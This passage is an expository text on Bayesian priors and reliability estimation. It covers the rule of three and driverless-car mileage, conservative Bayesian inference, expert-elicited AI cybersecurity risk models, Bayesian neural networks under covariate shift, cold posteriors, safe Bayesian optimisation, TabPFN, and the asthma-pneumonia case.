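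Robins and Wasserman agree that such priors work, but call the approach "frequentist pursuit" because the analyst picks the prior to reproduce an answer that the simple formula already gives. They write, "There is nothing wrong with it, but why bother?" They add that an honest subjective Bayesian may not be entitled to such a prior. Suppose the analyst asks the person who wrote the scan formula what they think the disease rates are. Under Robins and Ritov's conditions, then seeing the formula should not change the analyst's beliefs about the rates, so the prior for θ must be independent of π.

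This last argument is weaker in practice than in theory, because analysts rarely get a full account of what the designer believed about 100,000 items. A hospital that gives some patients four times the chance of a scan usually has a reason, and the formula is good evidence of that reason. A prior that depends on π then encodes real domain knowledge. But analysts need some skill to notice that the prior should depend on π, and if they forget, nothing in the posterior will show the mistake.

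### Where the weighting formula fails

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator has its own problems. Its estimates can exceed 100%, it uses nothing from the record except π(x), and a few heavily weighted patients can dominate it. *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) retells a story that the statistician Debabrata Basu used to make fun of the estimator. A circus owner plans to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing Sambo, a typical one, and multiplying by 50. The circus statistician insists on random selection, giving Sambo a 99% chance and splitting the remaining 1% equally among the other 49. Sambo is selected, and the formula estimates the whole herd's weight at 100/99 of Sambo's. If Jumbo, the biggest, had been selected, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

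The estimator is still unbiased, since the rare huge overestimates balance the frequent underestimates, but that doesn't help an owner who will weigh one elephant once. A common fix, the Hájek estimator, divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights instead of by the population size. With a sample of one elephant, its estimate of the herd's total weight is 50 times the weight of the elephant picked, which is the same as the owner's method. The Hájek estimator is slightly biased but usually more stable.

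Better versions also use the rest of the record. Robins and Wasserman recommend one that fits a regression for the outcome with 1/π(x) as a predictor, then averages the predicted risk over everyone. Several Bayesian estimators likewise accept a small bias to reduce variance. Datta and Polson compare this with the gains from shrinking several noisy estimates towards each other, but their proof that the Bayesian estimators converge on the right answer assumes that outcomes are missing completely at random. That assumption fails at the hospital, where whether a patient is scanned depends on their record.

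### When the design does the work

A randomised medical trial has the same structure as the hospital example. Each patient has two possible outcomes, one on the drug and one on placebo, and the trial reveals only one of them. The investigators know the probability of each assignment, often one half, because they set it. As *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) points out, this is enough to guarantee an unbiased estimate of the treatment's average effect without any assumption about which patients do well. When every patient has the same probability of getting the drug, the weighting makes hardly any difference, and the analyst can compare the averages of the two groups.

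The guarantee disappears if the probabilities are unknown. *Causal Etiology* reports Robins and Ritov's proof that no estimator is uniformly consistent in this case. This applies to medical records, where doctors chose who got which drug, and to trial patients who drop out for their own reasons. Any analysis then depends on assumptions about why the data are missing, and the people who treated the patients may know things that belong in a prior.

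Large samples reduce what even an accurate prior can add. With 400 children instead of 40, the standard test has more than 99% power at a true response rate of 30%, so data from the 40 adults can add almost nothing. Using the adult data at full weight would still raise the type I error rate from about 5% to about 12%. With 40 children, the standard test misses 58% of drugs with a 30% response rate, so a regulator has a much stronger reason to consider whether the adults' results apply to children.

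## What can be concluded about failures that have never been observed?

A trial with 40 children gives the regulator some responders to count, but for the failures that matter most in safety work, such as a fatal crash or a reactor accident, the count is often zero. A record with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit is often far weaker than the claim people want to make.

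### The rule of three

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ. The non-Bayesian 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if a failure has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability is about 3/n. If none of 300 patients has a certain side effect, the bound is about 1%. That is ten times the true rate of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000.

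*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just bounding it, would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

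### The driverless record in 2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If nobody had died in a crash involving those cars, the upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate.

Waymo's main safety figures don't separate deaths from serious injuries, though. They imply three crashes with a serious injury or worse, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. If those three crashes included one death, the mileage needed to show that Waymo's death rate is no higher than the human rate rises from 275 million to about 435 million. If they included three deaths, it rises to about 710 million.

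For serious crashes in general, the evidence is much stronger. A 95% confidence interval based on three events runs from 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles, and the human benchmark is 0.21, more than six times the upper end. The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk ones, and isn't adjusted for the time of day, but the effect of these flaws would have to be very large to explain the twentyfold difference between the benchmark and the observed rate.

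Deaths would also have fallen by 95% if the same share of serious crashes were fatal for Waymo as for human drivers, but that share may differ because the mix of crashes does. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. An analyst who assumes a share has to base it on knowledge of how crashes kill people, so the conclusion about deaths depends on a prior even with 271 million miles of data.

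Kalra and Paddock's pessimism about testing before release still holds, because Waymo collected most of its miles while carrying passengers. Waymo says it decides whether its cars are ready through a safety case, a structured argument supported by test results, and uses the crash figures as a check afterwards.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

A Bayesian analyst can ask for something more useful than a bound, such as the probability that a system will keep working. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed how little a clean record says about this if the analyst starts from ignorance. Suppose a system fails at a constant unknown rate λ per hour, and the prior for λ is flat. After t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is

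$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda (t+s)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda} = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

When s equals t, the probability is one half. A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of surviving a second year. To have a 99% chance of surviving the next year, it would need to have run for 99 years without failing.

Several priors can express this ignorance, and the choice among them changes the result. A Jeffreys prior raises the even chance to 71%, and a prior that is flat on the logarithm of λ gives no valid posterior, as also happens with the between-group standard deviation. But none of the usual priors for expressing ignorance makes a short failure-free record strong evidence of a very low failure rate. To reach that conclusion, the analyst has to know something about the system beyond its record.

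### Taking the worst prior that fits

Engineers usually know something about a system that has never failed. They may have checked the design, tested the parts and built similar systems. But they can't justify a complete prior distribution over failure rates. Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. The assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at most some very low value ε. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that is worst for the claim being made.

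Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most p, where p is larger than ε, and there have been no failures in n trials. The worst prior has just two points. It puts all of θ at ε itself, the highest rate the assessor's statement allows, because a higher rate makes a clean record less likely. It puts the remaining 1−θ just above p, where the system breaks the claim but has the best possible chance of a clean record. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove a more general version that allows for failures. Without failures, the posterior confidence in the claim is at least

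$$\frac{A}{A+B}, \qquad A=\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n, \quad B=(1-\theta)(1-p)^n$$

If ε = 0.0001, p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, then (1−ε)ⁿ is 0.74 and (1−p)ⁿ is 0.050, so the clean record multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by about 15.

| Assessor's θ | Confidence after 3,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 830 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 3,270 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 5,710 |

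The rule of three would require 2,995 trials. The conservative method therefore requires fewer trials than the non-Bayesian one when θ is above about 0.56, and more when it is below. The 95% has a different meaning in each method, as it does for credible and confidence intervals.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars, with ε set at a hundredth of the human death rate. To be 95% confident that its cars are no worse than human drivers, a company would need 69 million miles without a death if θ = 0.9 and 476 million if θ = 0.1. The method never supports a claim that the death rate is below ε, however many miles the cars drive, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in a lower rate.

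### Where θ comes from

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and turned out to be as good as intended. The assessor would then lower the figure to allow for doubts about the records, and might raise it after failure-free simulations. They see the best prospects in cars with a simple backup, such as a monitor that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify a simple system by conventional means. Engineers don't have the same tools for the machine-learning software that does most of the driving.

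The 69 million miles only raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, so most of the 95% confidence comes from the prior. If θ should have been 0.5, the same record supports 68% confidence, and if it should have been 0.1, it supports 19%. An assessor who starts with θ = 0.95 needs no miles to reach 95% confidence. The method protects against unjustified details in the shape of the prior but not against an overconfident θ, and experts' stated confidence is often too high. A regulator should therefore examine θ at least as closely as the mileage, and ask for the list of similar systems used to choose it.

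The method becomes very strict after a failure. Zhao and colleagues also assume a floor on the death rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since even perfect software can't prevent a tyre from bursting. After a single death, the worst prior moves the "good car" from ε down to this floor, where a death is almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence against the car being good. By their formula, the mileage needed with θ = 0.9 then jumps from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² would cut that to about 920 million. Because the choice of floor matters this much after a death but makes no difference before one, an assessor should justify it before the first failure.

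### New cities, new software and dependent failures

A fleet's record also combines miles driven with different software in different places. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, all those miles count. With 99% confidence, the company needs another 19 million miles without a death in the new city. With 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the 69 million it would need if it ignored the first city and had the original θ for the second. This is because the assessor's belief about the second city now comes only through the comparison with the first, and that comparison is much weaker than θ = 0.9. The same calculation applies to a major software update.

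The worst prior depends on the claim as well. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, study the probability that software will handle its next demands correctly, where a demand might be a signal to shut down a reactor. They require a 99% probability that it will handle the next 46 correctly. With a flat prior on the failure probability, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three ranges of failure probability, and assumes the worst case within each, the requirement rises to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges divide. The smooth shape of the flat prior, which nobody had argued for, therefore reduced the requirement by more than 30,000 demands. With only two ranges, a single failure cuts the worst-case probability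 to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it.

All of these calculations assume that trials are independent. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from this assumption can change the conservative answer a lot. Such departures are likely in software, because a fault triggered by one unusual input will probably recur when similar inputs follow.

### Risk models for advanced AI

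Some dangers have no useful record of trials. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early models of AI risk must rely heavily on expert judgement because there are few precedents, and notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does the same for power plants.

The most detailed attempt so far comes from the research organisation SaferAI and its collaborators. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one, they calculate the expected damage per year as

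$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step of the attack, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The team arranges all these quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which.

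The team first estimates each input assuming attackers have no AI, using threat reports, past cases and an expert's review. Experts then estimate how the input would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve a particular task from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition problems, or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. The team approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts.

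A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The calculation uses no data on actual AI-assisted damage, so its output is still only the experts' prior.

Multiplying estimates can turn small disagreements into large ones. If an attack has ten steps, an expert who gives each step an 80% chance of success gets 11% overall, while one who says 90% gets 35%. The uncertainty in the product also depends on whether the errors are correlated. If each of the four main quantities is uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction, their product is uncertain by a factor of 9 when the errors are independent and by a factor of 81 when they all go the same way. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, that they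 don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more people.

### How far apart the estimates are

The nine experts agreed much better on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. They disagreed more about quantities as the AI system became more capable. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently having overlooked the baseline. An expert whose estimates are far from the group's should arguably give a wider range, but the correlation between distance from the group and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts.

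The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In the ransomware scenario, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth. The humans' average was above the 75th percentile of their own distribution, so a few very high values determined much of it.

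Some results are partly products of the method. In two of the nine scenarios, the estimates implied that the AI systems of late 2025 made attacks less harmful. The language model did predict that clumsy AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but it also tended to give narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, and this can lower the mean even when the most likely value stays the same. The team calculates the mean as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. If the most likely number of attackers is 10, narrowing the range from 5–100 to 8–14 lowers the mean from about 24 to about 10.

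Murray and colleagues acknowledge these limits. In the cybersecurity report, they "do not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making" for now, and describe the results as illustrations rather than forecasts. They think experts can use the numbers to find exactly where they disagree, defenders to decide which steps of an attack to block, and evaluators to see where a new benchmark would reduce the most uncertainty. In the methodology paper, they add that the model gives zero probability to any route it leaves out, and that it probably underestimates total risk where rare disasters cause much of the damage. The model also leaves out new defences, which pushes its risk estimate up.

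They argue that a number is still better than a word like "significantly" because it can be checked against events. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its inputs need review. This argument is fair for cybercrime, where people count losses every year, although ransom payments fluctuate so much that only a large error would be obvious. It is much weaker for the loss of control of an AI system, which they also hope to model, because the first clear evidence that an estimate is wrong could be the disaster itself.

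### When to give a bound, or no estimate

When there is a long record of trials that resemble future use, the report should give a bound on the failure rate and the conditions behind it, such as the cities and software version. If the bound is too weak for the decision, a prior won't necessarily fix this. As Murray and colleagues point out in the methodology paper, US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A million test hours without a failure give a bound of 3 per million hours, which is 3,000 times too weak. With conservative Bayesian inference, an engineer could then reach 95% confidence that the requirement is met only by starting with almost exactly 95% confidence. In that case, the report should give the weak bound along with the engineering evidence for believing that the true failure rate is lower.

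An upper bound on a failure rate can also become outdated. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how common they can be. By the rule of three, 30 years without an attack of a given kind would put the yearly rate below about 10%. But this bound applies only while conditions resemble those of the past 30 years, and it might no longer hold if a new technology made such attacks easier. It would then be no more than a starting point for expert judgement about the years ahead.

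When there is no relevant record and the experts' answers fall on both sides of the decision threshold, the analyst should decline to give a single estimate. Suppose a regulator's limit is $1 billion of expected damage a year from an attack, and one group of experts estimates $300 million while another estimates $3 billion. Averaging them would produce a number on one side of the limit and hide that the answer depends on whom the analyst asked. Reporting both figures and the input that accounts for the difference is more useful. If both groups agree on which step of the attack to block, the regulator can act on that without settling the estimate of total damage.

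A regulator can limit exposure to a possible failure without estimating its rate, for example by capping the mileage of driverless cars. Even if the cars killed people at ten times the human rate, 10 million miles would lead to about one death. More common harms also give an earlier warning. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars do better. Showing the same for deaths would take 275 million miles without a death.

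## Why do priors fail in unexpected ways in neural networks and other black-box models?

People can argue about a prior on a car's death rate because everyone knows what a death per million miles means. The adjustable numbers in a neural network, called weights, have no such familiar meaning. The network turns inputs, such as the pixels of an image, into predictions through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Even a small network has thousands of weights, and no expert can say whether a particular one is more likely to be 0.2 or −0.5.

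A Bayesian analysis of a neural network needs a prior for every weight. Analysts usually give each weight an independent normal distribution with a mean of zero, mostly out of convention. This prior in weight space also implies a prior in function space, because each setting of the weights makes the network a particular function from inputs to predictions. An expert could judge the function-space prior, for example by asking how often two similar patients would get very different risks, but the only practical way to see what it looks like is to simulate from it.

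In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew the weights of ResNet-20, an image-recognition network, from a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1. They then ran the network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A typical draw put most of the probability on the same few classes whatever the photograph showed. The average over 100 draws was close to equal for all ten classes, so checking only the average would not have revealed the problem.

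The likely cause is the same as in the regression with 100 factors, where modest priors together implied near certainty. If a class's score is the sum of 1,000 outputs, each about 1 in size and multiplied by such a weight, the gap between two classes' scores has a standard deviation of about 45. Even a gap of 5 makes one class about 150 times as probable as the other. Wenzel and colleagues got similar results when they scaled the prior to the size of each layer.

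### Inputs that never vary

Simulating from the prior on the training images doesn't reveal every problem. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, some pixels near the border are black in every training image, which means their value is zero. The network multiplies the weights for those pixels by zero, so the weights have no effect on the likelihood. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, prove that if the prior for such a weight w is independent of the other weights, the data D leave it unchanged:

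$$p(w \mid D) = p(w)$$

Ordinary training happens to avoid the problem. It looks for the single most probable set of weights, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, which puts each idle weight at zero, the peak of its prior. A border pixel that lights up in a new image therefore has no effect. A full Bayesian analysis instead averages the predictions of many sets of weights drawn from the posterior, and in each set the idle weights have random values. Suppose their standard deviation is 0.1 and fog in a new image changes 100 border pixels from 0 to 1. The input to each unit in the first layer then shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.1 = 1. The effects of these shifts would average out to zero in a linear model, but they don't in a network, because it responds nonlinearly.

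The same thing happens in any direction in which the training inputs don't vary. For example, if two percentages in a hospital's records always add up to 100, the training data contain no information about how the network should respond to any other total, which might appear after a change in laboratory software.

Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way of sampling from a posterior, to make sure that a crude approximation wasn't responsible. Even with small networks, each run took hours on eight processors. In their tests on MNIST, a Bayesian network classified 98% of normal digits correctly but less than 25% of digits with the brightness turned up, where guessing would give about 10%. They also cite an earlier result for ResNet-20, in which the Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP solution on ordinary CIFAR-10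 photographs but got only 44% of heavily pixelated ones right, compared with 69% for the MAP solution.

The Bayesian network also did worse when there were few training images, which is when a prior is supposed to help most. With 50 digits, its accuracy was 53%, compared with 66% for the MAP solution. With 100 digits, the accuracies were 65% and 74%, and with 1,000 both were 90%. A small sample leaves more directions unexplored, and the random weights in those directions add noise to the predictions.

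Izmailov and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise to the images only along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. This hurt the Bayesian network much more than the MAP solution, while noise along the 50 most variable directions affected both about equally. Cruder approximations to the posterior often perform well under such shifts because they stay close to MAP solutions, so their success is not evidence that the exact posterior would do well.

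Their remedy is a prior for the first layer that depends on how the inputs vary:

$$w \sim \text{Normal}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \varepsilon I)$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a tiny constant. A pixel that never varies contributes nothing to Σ, so its weight has a variance of only ε and stays close to zero. This prior improved accuracy under most kinds of corruption, although the Bayesian network still did worse than the MAP solution when the contrast changed. When ten pixels gave away the right answer in the training images but not in the test images, accuracy was 87.0% with the new prior, compared with 90.8% with the standard one, because the new prior allowed larger weights on the misleading pixels.

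A prior that sets a weight to zero when its input is never active in training is a sensible default for a border pixel but not for a fire alarm. If the alarm never went off in the training data, the network's output would barely change when it went off in use. An engineer has to identify inputs like the alarm, because they can't be told apart from border pixels using the training data alone.

### Posteriors that improve when altered

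Bayesian networks can also predict poorly when the new inputs resemble the old ones. Wenzel and colleagues compared the proper posterior with versions raised to a power:

$$p_T(\theta \mid y) \propto \left[\,p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,\right]^{1/T}$$

A temperature T of 1 gives the ordinary posterior from Bayes' theorem. A temperature below 1 gives a "cold" posterior, which is more concentrated on the best-fitting weights. Setting T = 0.1 counts each training example ten times and also sharpens the prior. This is the opposite of the tempered posteriors described earlier, which weaken the likelihood to guard against misspecification.

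On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20's predictions improved markedly when the posterior temperature T was below 0.1. A network that classified film reviews as positive or negative did best with T between about 0.01 and 0.2. At T = 1, the standard Bayes posterior, both networks did worse than with ordinary training. Earlier researchers had also used cold posteriors (T < 1), at least one of them because of a programming mistake, and Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well without one.

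If the prior and likelihood were right, T = 1 would give the best predictions on average, so Wenzel and colleagues looked for a fault in the calculation, the likelihood or the prior. They checked the calculation on data simulated from the prior, where T = 1 has to be best, and their method found that it was. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, which was stronger in larger networks. They suspected the prior but could not show that it was the only cause.

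Several other explanations concern the likelihood. One is that image datasets often include only pictures whose labels are clear. If three annotators must agree on a label, and the model gives that label probability p, the chance that all three choose it is p³. The picture therefore carries as much evidence as three ordinary ones, but the usual likelihood counts it once. A cold posterior partly corrects this, though *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that this selection accounts for only part of the effect. Another explanation is data augmentation, which means also training on flipped or shifted copies of each picture. It is unclear how much evidence a copy should count for. Augmentation can't be the whole explanation either, because the film-review network used no such copies.

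*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the cold posterior effect with curation alone, with data augmentation alone and with the prior alone, so the effect probably has no single cause. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the effect occurs only if the ordinary Bayesian posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the data less closely than it should. Underfitting is plausible in a network with more weights than training examples, because each extra weight adds a prior but no data. The same paper cites researchers who attribute the effect to inaccurate calculation, and others who found that a better prior helps in some cases but not all.

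An analyst can choose the temperature that predicts best on data held back from training. This is reasonable if the new cases will resemble the held-back ones, but it does not protect against a shift in the data. Izmailov and colleagues tried T = 0.01 on corrupted MNIST digits, and it helped with some kinds of noise, worsened results for brighter images, and did not significantly improve results on average. Tuning the temperature also changes what the probabilities mean, because the posterior no longer follows from the stated prior and likelihood.

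### Which settings are safe to try?

A Gaussian process seems to avoid the trouble with weights because it is a prior on functions. The analyst chooses a kernel, a formula that uses the distance between two settings to calculate how strongly their results are correlated. Its length scale parameter controls how quickly that correlation fades with distance. Engineers use Gaussian processes in Bayesian optimisation, which searches for a machine's best setting in as few trials as possible.

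Safe Bayesian optimisation requires that no trial fall below a safety limit. Researchers have used it to tune drones and the electrical stimulation of patients' brains. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from a setting known to be safe. After each trial it updates a Gaussian process, which gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every setting, and calculates the range μ ± βσ. It then uses the lower end of that range and a limit on how steeply performance can change to decide which other settings are safe to try.

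Everything depends on the multiplier β. If the machine's true performance curve were a random draw from the Gaussian process, a β of 2 would cover the truth about 95% of the time at any one setting. But there is one fixed machine, and the range has to hold at all settings throughout the search. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a formula that guarantees this with probability 1 − δ:

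$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\!\left(I+\frac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right)\right)}$$

R limits the size of the measurement noise, λ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes, and K_t contains the kernel's values for the settings tried so far. B is an upper limit on the performance curve's norm, which measures how large and uneven the curve is relative to the kernel. Mathematicians understand this norm well, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a limit on it from what engineers know about a machine. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms relying on such a limit are safe in practice.

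The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that engineers usually set β to 2 or 3 instead of using the formula, which often invalidates the guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues tested the consequences on 100 artificial performance curves with a norm of 10, running each method 10,000 times per curve. Final performance is relative to the best possible.

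| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial | Unsafe runs on the worst curve | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Slope limit only | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 91% |

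Setting B too low is dangerous, and setting it too high often prevents the search from starting. The guarantee allowed unsafe trials in at most 1% of runs, so a rate of 13.4% on one curve is a serious failure.

The last row is their alternative, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO). It still uses the Gaussian process to decide where to look, but not to decide what is safe. Suppose measurement errors never exceed E and performance never changes by more than L per unit of distance between settings. If a trial at x gives the result y, then another setting x′ is safe whenever

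$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

where d is the distance between the two settings and h is the safety limit. For example, if a trial scores 8, the limit is 5, errors are at most 0.5 and the slope is at most 2, the true score is at least 7.5 and every setting within 1.25 units is safe. This holds with certainty if the two limits are right, whatever kernel or β the engineer uses. A poor prior then makes the search slower but not more dangerous.

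If the slope could reach 4, a setting 1.25 units away could score as low as 2.5. Fiedler and colleagues calculated the slope limit for each test curve from the curve itself and added 10%, which an engineer can't do with an unfamiliar machine. Their results therefore show how well the method works with a good limit, not how often engineers would choose one. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, argue that slope limits are about as hard to estimate as the norm. They also give an example of how a slope can become extreme close to danger. A system that multiplies its distance from equilibrium by 0.9999 at every step settles down, but one that multiplies it by 1.0001 moves further and further away.

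Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate the norm from the data. They simulate 1,000 random curves that fit the measurements so far and take a value near the top of the simulated norms as the limit. In a test on 200 artificial curves, the limit was too low for only two. On a real pendulum, their algorithm improved the controller over 30 trials, none of which was unsafe. But the guarantee assumes that the real curve comes from the same source as the simulated ones, and they acknowledge that this assumption amounts to imposing a prior.

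Still, the slope limit has an advantage over the norm because engineers understand it and measurements can contradict it. If two trials a distance d apart differ by more than Ld + 2E, at least one of the limits is wrong. Engineers can also use less certain knowledge to speed up the search, where a mistake only wastes time. The review describes a team that built a kernel from simulations of a robot and cut the number of parameters to search from 50 to 2. Such efforts seem uncommon. Only three of the 110 hardware studies the review covers reported using a prior mean for the Gaussian process other than zero or a constant.

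### When a simulator is the prior

TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, avoids weight priors in another way. It trains on a huge number of tables generated by a computer program. For each table, the network receives some rows with their answers and predicts the answers for the rest. A user can then give it a real table, and it predicts the answers for new rows without further training. Its predictions approximate those of a Bayesian analysis whose prior is the program that generated the training tables. Researchers call this kind of model a prior-data fitted network (PFN).

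Artificial tables are easier for people to inspect than weights. But the program that generates them has to produce tables of every kind, and nobody designed it to represent a particular hospital's patients. If training works perfectly, the network's probabilities are calibrated on average over the artificial tables, just as the credible intervals in the drug example were right on average over drugs whose response rates followed the prior. The network's probabilities may still be badly off for any one real table.

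In practice, TabPFN's calibration has been good on data that resemble its training examples. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) tested it on images and text that other networks had converted into columns of numbers. Over 22,820 evaluations, it had the best average rank among the methods compared on two measures of how well probabilities match outcomes, though logistic regression, a much simpler method, was slightly more accurate at picking the right class. The paper also adjusted the other methods with temperature scaling, which uses held-back data to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. This lowered their calibration error to the level of unadjusted TabPFN, but TabPFN still did better on the other measure. A good part of its advantage is therefore available without a prior, if there are enough data to hold some back.

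The results are less reassuring when new cases differ from the old ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine such models, including four versions of TabPFN, on data about home-equity credit, voting and lead exposure in children. All nine did worse on the shifted data, by 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the kind of shift. The paper presents its results as support for using the models in high-stakes fields, but three datasets are thin evidence for that. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) covers 14 datasets, including heart disease and hospital readmission, and finds accuracy losses ranging from negligible to catastrophic, so it focuses on warning users when a shift does harm.

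These failures probably occur because the usual training scheme draws the rows with answers and the rows to predict from the same source, so the network trains only on cases where the rows are exchangeable. A change in a hospital's admission policy breaks that assumption, and the network has not been trained to detect such changes.

### The asthma patients who looked safe

A model can also do harm when its predictions are accurate. The computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, which could help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but the team had also trained a rule-based model on the same data. One of the rule-based model's rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia, according to Caruana's account of the project, the AAAS's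 *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

The doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia patients that hospitals usually admitted asthmatics at once, often to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. Suppose that 10% of all pneumonia patients die, but that the rate for asthmatics is 20% with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care. A model trained on hospital records would correctly predict 5% for asthmatics, but a hospital that used this prediction to send them home would expose them to a risk of 20% or more.

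No prior on a network's weights would have prevented this, and more data would only have increased the model's confidence in the 5%. Caruana (2017) noted that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and worried that it contained other such patterns that the rules had not revealed. Collecting the right data would have meant withholding intensive care from asthmatics, which would have been unethical. The doctors' knowledge was the only available evidence about what would happen without that care.

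Caruana later used generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each factor:

$$\text{log-odds of death} = \beta_0 + f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{asthma}) + f_3(\text{heart disease}) + \dots$$

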